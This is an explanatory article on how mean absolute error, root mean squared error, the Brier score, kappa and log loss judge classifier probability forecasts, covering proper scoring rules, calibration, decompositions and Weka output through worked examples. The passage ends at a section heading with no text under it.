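# Root mean squared error, absolute error, kappa and calibration as measures of a classifier's probability forecasts

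## What a classifier forecasts and how the error figures are calculated

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or ordinary mail, or tumours into malignant or benign. Most classifiers learn from past cases whose class is known. For a new case, many of them choose a class and also give each class a number, which people read as a probability. Software then compares the classifier's output with the actual classes and reports common figures such as the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and kappa.

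Root mean squared error and absolute error compare a classifier's probabilities with the outcomes, while kappa compares only the classes it chose with the actual classes. None of the three directly measures calibration, such as whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. One classifier can therefore have a lower error than another and still be less well calibrated.

### Probability forecasts and labels

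A probability forecast is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that a case belongs to a class. A label is the single class that the software or its user then picks for the case, usually by comparing the forecast with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the label "event", which hides the difference between them.

The threshold need not be 0.5. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. A common recommendation is a threshold of 10%, because missing a cancer does more harm than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. At 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary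 advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so one could label a woman with a forecast of 20% "high risk" and another could label her "low risk".

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. In the data on which Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%. The true probability is the chance of the event in a single case, given everything relevant about that case. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares it to the bias of a coin, with a different coin for each patient. If a patient's true probability of returning to hospital within 30 days is 0.2, we can observe whether the patient returns, but not the 0.2. Averaging the outcomes of similar patients gives an estimate for the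 group, but the individual's true probability stays unknown. Researchers can compare a forecast with the true probability directly only in a simulation, where they choose the true probabilities and generate outcomes from them.

Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases in which the event occurs from cases in which it does not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If each case with the event is paired with each case without it, this area is the share of pairs in which the case with the event has the higher forecast. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

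A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. ADNEX had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 in the test data. Dividing all its forecasts by 100 would leave the area unchanged, since the patients would stay in the same order, but as Van Calster and colleagues point out, even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. If a forecaster instead gives every patient the base rate, the forecasts match the observed frequencies but don't distinguish one patient from another. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, made this point about rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster uses each probability, and he considered forecasts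 near 0 or 1 generally the most useful.

### The formulas

Let pᵢ be the probability forecast for the event in case i, and let yᵢ be the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For n cases:

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|
- Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √(Brier score)

If a classifier gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the event happens, the absolute error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. If the event does not happen, the errors are 0.8 and 0.64. The second outcome therefore adds four times as much to the MAE as the first, and sixteen times as much to the Brier score. The square root of the Brier score is the RMSE, which is on the same scale as the forecasts and ranks forecasters on the same cases in the same order.

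The Brier score has the same formula as the mean squared error, which causes confusion. Hoessly notes that the mean squared error typically compares an estimate with the true value, whereas the Brier score compares a probability with an outcome of 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.8 therefore always has some error, even when the true probability is 0.8. As a reference point, a forecaster who always gives 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time and so has a Brier score of 0.25 and an RMSE of 0.5.

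Kappa uses labels only. *Weka Error Measurements*, a university handout, describes it as a measure of agreement between the predicted and the true classes, corrected for chance:

- Kappa: κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of cases with the right label. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the share of cases given a label multiplied by the share that belong to that class, summed over all classes. Kappa is 1 when all labels are right and 0 when they agree with the true classes only as often as expected by chance.

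Weka is a machine-learning toolkit from the University of Waikato in New Zealand. The *WEKA Manual* (Bouckaert, Frank and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a decision tree predicts from the weather whether people will play golf. The data cover 14 days, and people played on nine of them. The tree predicts play on ten days and gets nine of the 14 labels right, so Pₒ is 9/14, or 0.643. Chance agreement is (10/14 × 9/14) + (4/14 × 5/14), or 0.561. Kappa divides the tree's small gain over chance, 0.082, by the largest possible gain, 0.439, which gives the 0.186 printed in the manual.

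### Four forecasters and 100 cases

This example uses 100 cases, split evenly into a high-risk group and a low-risk group. In the high-risk group, the true probability of the event is 0.9, and the event happens in 45 of the 50 cases. In the low-risk group, the true probability is 0.1, and the event happens in five. The base rate is therefore 0.5. Real counts would vary around these values, but using the expected counts keeps the arithmetic simple.

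Forecaster A gives 0.5 for every case. Forecaster B gives 1 for the high-risk cases and 0 for the low-risk ones. Forecaster C gives 0.9 and 0.1, the true probabilities. Forecaster D also separates the two groups, but its forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 are too close to 0.5.

| Forecaster | High-risk forecast | Low-risk forecast | MAE | Brier score | RMSE | Kappa (threshold 0.5) | Gap between forecast and frequency |
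|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.316 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.300 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.424 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

B, C and D all lean the right way in 90 cases (45 high-risk events and 45 low-risk non-events) and the wrong way in ten. B has no error in the 90 and an error of 1 in the ten, which makes both the MAE and the Brier score 10/100. C is off by 0.1 in the 90 and by 0.9 in the ten:

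- MAE = (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.18
- Brier score = (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09
- RMSE = √0.09 = 0.300

The same sums for D use errors of 0.4 and 0.6.

Kappa is calculated from labels, and a threshold of 0.5 gives B, C and D identical labels, 90 of them correct. Half the labels are "event" and half the cases are events, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A's forecasts are all exactly 0.5, so they all get the same label, whichever way the software breaks the tie. That label is correct half the time, which equals chance agreement, so A's kappa is 0. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would leave kappa at 0.8 for B and C but reduce it to 0 for D.

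The last column measures calibration as the difference between a forecast and how often the event happened among the cases given that forecast. When B forecasts 1, the event happens 90% of the time, a gap of 0.10. When D forecasts 0.6, it also happens 90% of the time, a gap of 0.30. A's single forecast of 0.5 equals the overall frequency, so its gap is 0. In practice, classifiers seldom give just two values, so people have to group nearby forecasts into bins before making this check.

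Only A differs from the others in discrimination. If each tied pair counts as half, the area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for A and 0.90 for B, C and D, which share the same value because they put the cases in the same order.

Each of the four measures ranks the forecasters in a different order. B has the lowest MAE, despite claiming certainty 100 times and being wrong ten times. C has the lowest RMSE, though only by 0.016. B, C and D tie for best on kappa, and A and C tie for best on calibration, even though A's forecasts contain no information about which cases are risky. Only C reports the true probabilities. We know this from the set-up, but in real cases the true probabilities are unknown, and someone who chose by MAE would pick B by a clear margin.

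### The figures in Weka's output

Many students and researchers meet these measures in the summary that Weka prints after testing a classifier. It lists the number of cases classified correctly and incorrectly, then kappa, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error, followed by two relative errors, which compare the classifier with a forecast made from the base rates alone. According to Weka's documentation, *Class Evaluation*, the mean absolute error for a problem with classes refers to the predicted probabilities. The root mean squared error does too, but kappa refers to the labels, and the summary has no heading or note to mark the difference.

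In the manual's primer on the program's output, Bouckaert and colleagues explain kappa in a sentence and then call the error values below it "not very meaningful for classification tasks", though reasonable for regression, the prediction of a quantity. The remark already appeared in WekaDoc's *Primer* for version 3.4.6, and neither text gives a reason. It is fair advice for someone who wants only labels, but misleading for anyone who means to use the probabilities. With two classes, the RMSE in the printout is the square root of the Brier score, whereas kappa does not use the probabilities.

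One real printout gives results for a random forest that combines 100 decision trees and was trained on 20 samples, ten from a class named "normal" and ten from a class named "RCC". In the first block of results, all 20 samples are classified correctly, so kappa is 1. The mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.096 and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is 0.1276. These errors are above zero because the forest did not always give the correct class a probability of 1. With two classes, an MAE of 0.096 means that the correct class received a probability of 0.904 on average. The RMSE is higher than the MAE because the errors were not all the same size.

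These excellent figures appear under the heading "Error on training data", which means that Weka scored the forest on the same 20 samples it had learned from. Further down are the results of cross-validation, in which the software repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. There the forest labelled 17 of the 20 samples correctly, with a kappa of 0.7, an MAE of 0.303 and an RMSE of 0.3571, nearly three times the training figure. The average probability for the correct class fell to about 0.70. The drop is sharper in the golf example, where the tree had a kappa of 1 and no error on its training data, but a kappa of 0.186 and an RMSE of 0.4818 in cross-validation. Bouckaert and colleagues warn that accuracy on the training set is usually too optimistic, and the same is true of the probability errors. With only 14 or 20 cases, even the cross-validated figures are rough.

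### More than two classes

With two classes, the calculation can use either one, because a forecast of p for the event means a forecast of 1 − p for the other class, and both forecasts are off by the same amount. With more classes, each case has several errors, and programs differ in how they combine them.

Weka adds up the squared errors over all the classes, divides by the number of classes, averages over the cases and takes the square root. As a result, a uniform forecast, which spreads the probability evenly over K classes and so contains no information, has a lower RMSE when there are more classes. Its error is 1 − 1/K for the correct class and 1/K for each of the others. The squares add up to (K − 1)/K, and dividing by K gives (K − 1)/K². This is 0.25 for two classes and 0.09 for ten, so the RMSE falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

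Forecaster C also had an RMSE of 0.3, for giving the true probabilities in a two-class problem. An RMSE of 0.3 in Weka's output can therefore come from the best possible forecasts for one set of cases or from complete ignorance about another. Even the worst possible forecast with ten classes, full certainty in a wrong class every time, has an RMSE of only √(2/10), or 0.447, which is lower than the 0.5 of a uniform two-class forecast. The MAE of the uniform forecast also falls, from 0.5 with two classes to 0.18 with ten. With ten classes, most of the errors being averaged are small, because most classes get little probability and do not happen.

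The score that Brier proposed in 1950 is the sum of squared errors over the classes, averaged over the cases. It runs from 0 to 2 however many classes there are. Brier's example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Both numbers are twice what the two-class formula gives (0.095 and 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1), because Brier counted both the error on "rain" and the equal error on "no rain".

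Current software has not settled on one version. In the Python library scikit-learn, the default setting of scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* halves Brier's sum for two classes, as is customary, and leaves it whole for three or more. The R package yardstick takes another course: yardstick's *brier_class* halves the sum whatever the number of classes. The differences are largest for problems with many classes, as the scores of a uniform forecast show:

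| How the squared errors are combined | Uniform forecast, two classes | Uniform forecast, ten classes | Worst possible, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes (Brier's original) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Half the sum | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Half the sum for two classes, full sum for more | 0.25 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Sum divided by the number of classes (Weka, before the square root) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

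As the number of classes grows, the uniform forecast scores worse under Brier's rule and better under Weka's. An example in scikit-learn's documentation shows how much the score for one set of forecasts depends on the rule. Three items belong to the classes eggs, ham and spam, and the forecasts give the correct class probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The squared errors over all classes add up to 0.44, and scikit-learn divides this by the number of items to get about 0.147. Yardstick would report half that, 0.073. Weka would also average over the three classes, which gives 0.049, and print the square root, an RMSE of 0.221.

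## Mathematical results on what squared error and absolute error reward

In the example of 100 cases, forecaster C gave the true probabilities and forecaster B rounded them to 0 and 1, yet B had the lower mean absolute error. More generally, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1, an overstated forecast has a lower expected absolute error than the true probability. With squared error, the true probability always has the lowest expected error.

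### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q. The forecaster's expected penalty for a forecast p is q times the penalty if the event happens, plus 1 − q times the penalty if it does not. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty, so that the forecaster does best only by reporting their real belief.

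Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy first clearly stated the general condition for such a rule in 1956.

Strict propriety also matters when people choose between classifiers. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) point out in *Weighted Brier Score* that if the measure is not strictly proper, a wrong model can score as well as the true one or better, even on an infinite amount of test data.

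### The two expected errors

Let the true probability be q and the forecast p. With probability q the event happens, and the absolute and squared errors are 1 − p and (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not happen, and they are p and p². The expected errors are therefore:

- Expected squared error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
- Expected absolute error = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q − (2q − 1)p

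In the first formula, q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecast can reduce it. The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so squared error is strictly proper. The second formula is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 1 if q is above 0.5 and at p = 0 if q is below 0.5. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include this as an exercise to show that absolute error is not proper.

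For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the formulas give:

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 1. The forecast of 1 has the lower expected absolute error, 0.30 compared with 0.42. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from the true probability and have the same expected squared error, but the expected absolute error is 0.34 for the overstated forecast of 0.9 and 0.50 for the forecast of 0.5.

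Absolute error rewards overstatement even when the forecaster knows almost nothing. Someone who believes an event has a 51% chance expects an absolute error of 0.4998 from forecasting 0.51 and 0.49 from forecasting 1. The gain is largest when the true probability is 0.75 or 0.25, where forecasting 1 or 0, respectively, cuts the expected error from 0.375 to 0.25.

This explains the result for B and C. In the high-risk group q is 0.9, so C's honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while B's forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.10. By symmetry, the errors are the same in the low-risk group. C has the lower expected squared error, 0.09 compared with 0.10 for B.

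Under a proper score, honest forecasts do best on average, but luck can reverse the order in a given sample. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 1 has a lower squared error than the honest forecast 70% of the time, but its squared error is higher by a larger margin the other 30%. Over the 100 cases, B beats C on the Brier score only if fewer than five outcomes are the ones both forecasters considered less likely. The expected number is ten, and the chance of fewer than five is about 2%.

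Like the Brier score, the RMSE does not reward overstatement, but only because the square root comes after the averaging. On a single case, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error. Averaging RMSEs calculated separately on many tiny test sets therefore brings back part of the reward for overstatement.

### Means, medians and other powers

The mean of an uncertain number is the guess that minimizes expected squared error, and the median, the value with at most half the probability on either side, minimizes expected absolute error. If an outcome is coded 0 or 1, its mean is q, the true probability of a 1. Its median is 1 when q is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5, because that value has more than half the probability.

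Absolute error rewards forecasting the median outcome. Raising a forecast by a small step reduces the error by that step for every outcome above the forecast and increases it by the same step for every outcome below. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the average error as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above it. If an event happens 70% of the time, 70% of the outcomes equal 1 and lie above any forecast below 1, so the average error keeps falling until the forecast reaches 1.

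With squared error, the effect of a small change in the forecast p depends on how far p is from the outcome. As p approaches 1, a further small increase reduces the error by less if the event happens and adds more to it if it doesn't. If the event has a probability of 0.7, the expected gain from a small increase is proportional to 0.7 × (1 − p) and the expected loss to 0.3 × p. The two are equal at p = 0.7.

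One might suspect that any power above 1 would do, but only the square works. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, work out the best report for errors raised to a power α. Their setting is the forecasting of quantities, but at each possible value the calculation is the one for a yes-or-no event. For α above 1, the best report is

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(α − 1)))

which equals q when α is 2. With q = 0.7, a power of 1.5 makes 0.84 the best report, and a power of 3 makes it 0.60. Powers between 1 and 2 thus encourage overstatement, and powers above 2 encourage hedging. At 1 and below, the best report is 0 or 1.

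### What remains when absolute error is made proper

Brehmer and Gneiting also describe a general way to make improper scores proper. Their method applies the original score to the report that would have the best expected score for someone who believed the stated forecast. Forecasters then have no reason to misstate their beliefs, because the method already makes any change that would have improved their expected score.

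For absolute error, the repair rounds each forecast to 0 or 1, so 0.7 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. The penalty is 0 if the rounded forecast matches the outcome and 1 if it doesn't, so the average penalty is the misclassification rate, the share of wrong labels at a threshold of 0.5. This score is proper, contrary to some blog claims that Brehmer and Gneiting mention, so it doesn't reward exaggeration. But it is not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, every forecast above 0.5, whether 0.51 or 0.99, has the same expected penalty of 0.3.

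Most machine-learning researchers report the misclassification rate, usually as accuracy (one minus that rate). Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for two-class problems at two of the conferences, with a share above 50%. The Brier score had a share below 15%, and log loss below 5%.

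### Forecasts of only 0 and 1

Some classifiers only give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Every error is then 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change it. The MAE and the Brier score both equal the share of wrong labels, and the RMSE is the square root of that share, as with forecaster B.

The pattern appears in *Prediction of relevant biomedical documents* (Thompson, Madan and Moore, 2015), which used Weka to predict which papers on the human microbiome a researcher would find relevant. Thompson and colleagues counted the papers the researcher had marked "maybe" first as relevant and then as not relevant. They tested a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a boundary, on 19 papers from 2011. They also cross-validated this method and a decision tree on about 200 papers.

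| Test | Wrong labels | MAE | RMSE | Square root of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 2011 papers, "maybe" as relevant | 57.90% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine, 2011 papers, "maybe" as not relevant | 36.84% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Support vector machine, cross-validation, "maybe" as relevant | 35.32% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Decision tree, cross-validation, "maybe" as relevant | 40.30% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

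In the first three rows, the MAE and RMSE restate the error rate and contain no information about probabilities. The decision tree's RMSE is below the square root of its error rate, as one would expect if some of its forecasts lay between 0 and 1. Squaring the RMSE gives a similar check for any two-class printout. If the result equals the MAE, apart from rounding, every forecast was 0 or 1. Any intermediate forecast makes the MAE larger than the squared RMSE.

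A second comparison, between the MAE and the Brier score, gives a hint about calibration. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, prove that a perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of exactly half its MAE. Forecasters A (Brier score 0.25, MAE 0.50) and C (0.09 and 0.18) fit this. The MAE minus twice the Brier score equals the average of (p − y)(1 − 2p), which is negative when forecasts are too extreme on balance, as with B (0.10 − 0.20), and positive when they are too close to 0.5, as with D (0.42 − 0.36).

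The random forest in Weka's printout had a cross-validated MAE of 0.303 and an RMSE of 0.3571. The MAE is larger than twice the squared RMSE, which is 0.255, so on balance the forecasts were too cautious for those 20 samples. Even if the two were equal, that would not prove good calibration, because overstatement in some cases can cancel understatement in others.

### Rare events and log loss

A strictly proper rule guarantees that the true probability wins. It does not settle which of two wrong forecasts is better, and here squared error can give an odd answer. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true probability of 0.1. One forecaster always says 0 and another always says 0.25. Their expected Brier scores are:

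- Forecast of 0: (0 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.10
- Forecast of 0.25: (0.25 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.1125

The forecaster who calls the event impossible gets the better score, although the event happens one time in ten. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" and the other forecast "not so bad".

Hoessly shows that a forecast that is off by e adds e² to the expected score, whatever the true probability. When the true probability is 0.1, a forecast of 0 therefore has a better expected score than a forecast of 0.25, because 0 is closer to 0.1. People often think about small probabilities in ratios instead, so the step from 0% to 10% seems far larger to them than a step of the same size in the middle of the scale.

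Which view is right depends on how the forecast will be used. The true risk is 10%, so someone whose threshold for acting is 5% should act. The forecast of 0.25 leads to that choice, unlike the forecast of 0. If the threshold is 20%, the forecast of 0.25 wrongly leads the person to act.

Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score and compare forecasts by their likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. This is equivalent to comparing them by log loss. For a forecast probability p, log loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, averaged over the cases. Log loss is also strictly proper. In Jewson's example, forecasting the true probability gives an expected log loss of 0.325, and forecasting 0.25 gives 0.398. Forecasting 0 gives an infinite expected loss, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches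 0.

The likelihood favours the forecast of 0.25 only in samples where the event happens at least once, not in every sample, as Jewson writes. In a sample of ten cases, the event has a 35% chance of never happening, and the forecast of 0 then has a perfect log loss.

For the four forecasters in the 100 cases, the choice of rule changes the order:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
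| A | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.10 | infinite |
| C | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.551 |

C is best on both. B is a close second on the Brier score but last on log loss, behind A, who said 0.5 every time. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule has to suit the purpose. Among forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

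*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes an objection to log loss that the Nobel laureate Reinhard Selten made in 1998. He wrote that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable, and he found this value judgment unacceptable. If an event given zero probability happens even once, the forecaster's average log loss is infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

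### Squared error as an average cost of decisions

The difference between the two rules becomes clearer if each forecast leads to a decision. Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast is above a threshold c. Acting when the event does not happen brings a loss of c, and failing to act when it does brings a loss of 1 − c. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from acting and q(1 − c) from not acting. The first minus the second is c − q, so acting has the lower expected loss exactly when q is above c. The threshold therefore reflects the relative size of the two losses, as the 10% threshold does for the tumour model ADNEX.

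Now let c take every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If the event happens, a forecast of p leads to a mistake at every threshold above p. If it does not happen, the mistakes occur at every threshold below p. The average costs are:

- Event happens: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2
- Event does not happen: ∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2

Either way, the result is half the squared error. Half the Brier score is therefore the average loss from decisions over all possible balances of costs, as Zhu and colleagues also show. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get a result without the half because they scale the two costs to add up to 2. Flores and colleagues also leave out the half, although their costs of c and 1 − c require it. The constant does not change the ranking of forecasters.

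An average over all thresholds can hide large differences at any one of them. For the four forecasters, the loss per case is:

| Forecaster | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| D | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the forecasts of A, C and D lead to action in all 100 cases. Each of the three has 50 false alarms, with a loss of 0.05 each, and no missed events, for a total loss of 2.5. B's forecasts lead to five missed events, with a loss of 0.95 each, and five false alarms, with a loss of 0.05 each, for a total of 5. B's loss is twice D's, even though D's Brier score is nearly twice B's. Someone who needs to act on small risks would therefore do worse by choosing B over D for its lower Brier score.

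Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the loss against the threshold, which gives a Murphy curve. They double the costs so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is lower than a rival's at every threshold is better for every decision-maker and on every proper scoring rule. In this example, C's curve is never above the others. The curves of B and D cross, so which of them is better depends on the threshold.

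Log loss averages over the same decisions but weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 for an event that then happens because it puts so much weight on people who would act on a tiny risk.

Evaluators can also choose other weights for the thresholds. In 2017, Assel and others objected that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues respond to this critique with versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues keep all thresholds but weight them by how common they are likely to be among patients. In their example, younger cancer patients might choose surgery at a 10% risk of progression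 and older ones at 20%, so a predicted risk of 15% would lead to different advice for the two groups.

The comparison still depends on choosing the right range of thresholds. In Jewson's example, the forecast of 0 still does better than the forecast of 0.25 over thresholds from 5% to 20%, causing a quarter as much avoidable loss. If only thresholds below 10% count, the forecast of 0.25 causes no avoidable loss and the forecast of 0 causes all of it.

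### When absolute error measures a real loss

The most developed defence of the MAE also starts from decisions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that a model has no expected loss until someone decides how to set the threshold, and that different ways of setting it make the expected loss equal to different familiar measures. If the user sets the threshold equal to c, the balance of costs, and all balances are equally likely, the expected loss is the Brier score. If the user picks the threshold uniformly at random from 0 to 1, regardless of the costs, the expected loss is the MAE, provided that the two kinds of mistake cost the same on average.

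The second result holds because a case with a forecast of p gets the label "event" when the random threshold falls below p, which has probability p. The label is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p if the event happens and p if it does not, which is the absolute error either way. With random thresholds, C's forecasts would lead to an average of 18 wrong labels in 100 cases, because a threshold above 0.9 or below 0.1 gives some cases the less likely label. B's would lead to only ten, because forecasts of 0 and 1 get the same labels at any threshold between them.

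In this setting, the MAE minus the Brier score is how much the user's expected loss falls when they know the costs and act on them. C's expected loss falls from 0.18 to 0.09. B's stays at 0.10 because its forecasts are all 0 or 1, so changing the threshold doesn't change its labels.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also show that a model with a poor Brier score can still be worth using. They compare a decision tree with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent. Naive Bayes ranks the cases well but gives unreliable probabilities. If users set the threshold equal to c, naive Bayes has the higher expected loss, 0.328 against 0.231 for the tree. If they instead choose the threshold so that the share of cases labelled positive equals c, which uses only the order of the forecasts, naive Bayes has the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248.

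They recommend the MAE only when nobody will know the costs, either when testing the model or when using it. They acknowledge that a random threshold may be unrealistic, but describe it as a possible worst case when information about costs is missing, unreliable or even malicious. They recommend the Brier score when users will know the costs and the model's probabilities are reliable.

A user who knows nothing about the costs can do better than a random threshold by fixing the threshold at 0.5. C's forecasts then lead to ten wrong labels, the same number as B's, and C's probabilities remain available if the costs become known later. B's lower MAE is an advantage only if someone else sets the threshold and ignores both the forecasts and the costs.

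## Mathematical results on the parts of squared error

Forecasters C and D sort the 100 cases into the same two groups, but D's Brier score is 0.18, twice C's 0.09, entirely because of the probabilities D assigns to the groups. Forecaster A's score is high, at 0.25, because A forecasts 0.5 for every case, which matches the overall frequency but does not sort the cases at all. The Brier score adds these two kinds of fault together, and they can be separated with a little algebra.

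### Deriving the split

Put all cases with the same forecast into one group. Group k has the forecast pₖ and contains a share wₖ of all cases, and the event happens in a share fₖ of the group. The average squared error within the group has the same form as the expected squared error, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability:

fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

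Averaging over the groups gives a split into two parts:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ wₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)

The sum on the left is the calibration term, which is zero if every forecast equals the frequency of the event in its group. The sum on the right, known as refinement, is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. It is low if the event happens to nearly all or nearly none of the cases in each group. Refinement depends only on how the cases are sorted into groups, because the forecasts pₖ do not appear in it. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits this version to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who published it in 1963.

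Ten years later another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, divided refinement further. The variance within groups equals the variance of all the outcomes minus the variance between groups. If ȳ is the base rate, the Brier score becomes the calibration term, minus resolution, plus the outcome variance:

- Calibration term = Σ wₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ wₖ(fₖ − ȳ)²
- Outcome variance = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Resolution lowers the score, so more of it is better. The outcome variance is the same for everyone who forecasts the same cases. The names can confuse readers of the older literature. Sanders used "resolution" for what is now called refinement, where less is better. Meteorologists often call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value means unreliable forecasts.

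For the 100 cases, the parts are:

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome variance | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

B, C and D all have a resolution of 0.4², or 0.16, because the event happens in 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and both frequencies are 0.4 away from the base rate. D's forecasts differ from these frequencies by 0.3, so its calibration term is 0.3², or 0.09.

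Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* derives the three parts without the algebra, by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. Replacing each of D's forecasts with the frequency in its group lowers the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.09, and this drop of 0.09 is the calibration term. Always forecasting the base rate gives a score of 0.25, which is the outcome variance. The corrected forecasts score 0.16 lower than that, and this difference is the resolution.

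Grouping similar forecasts into bins, as analysts must with most real classifiers, biases the estimated parts. Yates offers another split that needs no groups:

Brier score = outcome variance + variance of the forecasts + (mean forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

For C this is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.32 = 0.09, and for B it is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.40 = 0.10. B's forecasts have the higher covariance with the outcomes, but their extra variance adds more to the error than the extra covariance subtracts. All four forecasters have a mean forecast of 0.5, which equals the base rate, so the squared difference between the two is zero. A check that compares only these two averages would therefore reveal no problem with B or D.

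### Lower error with worse calibration

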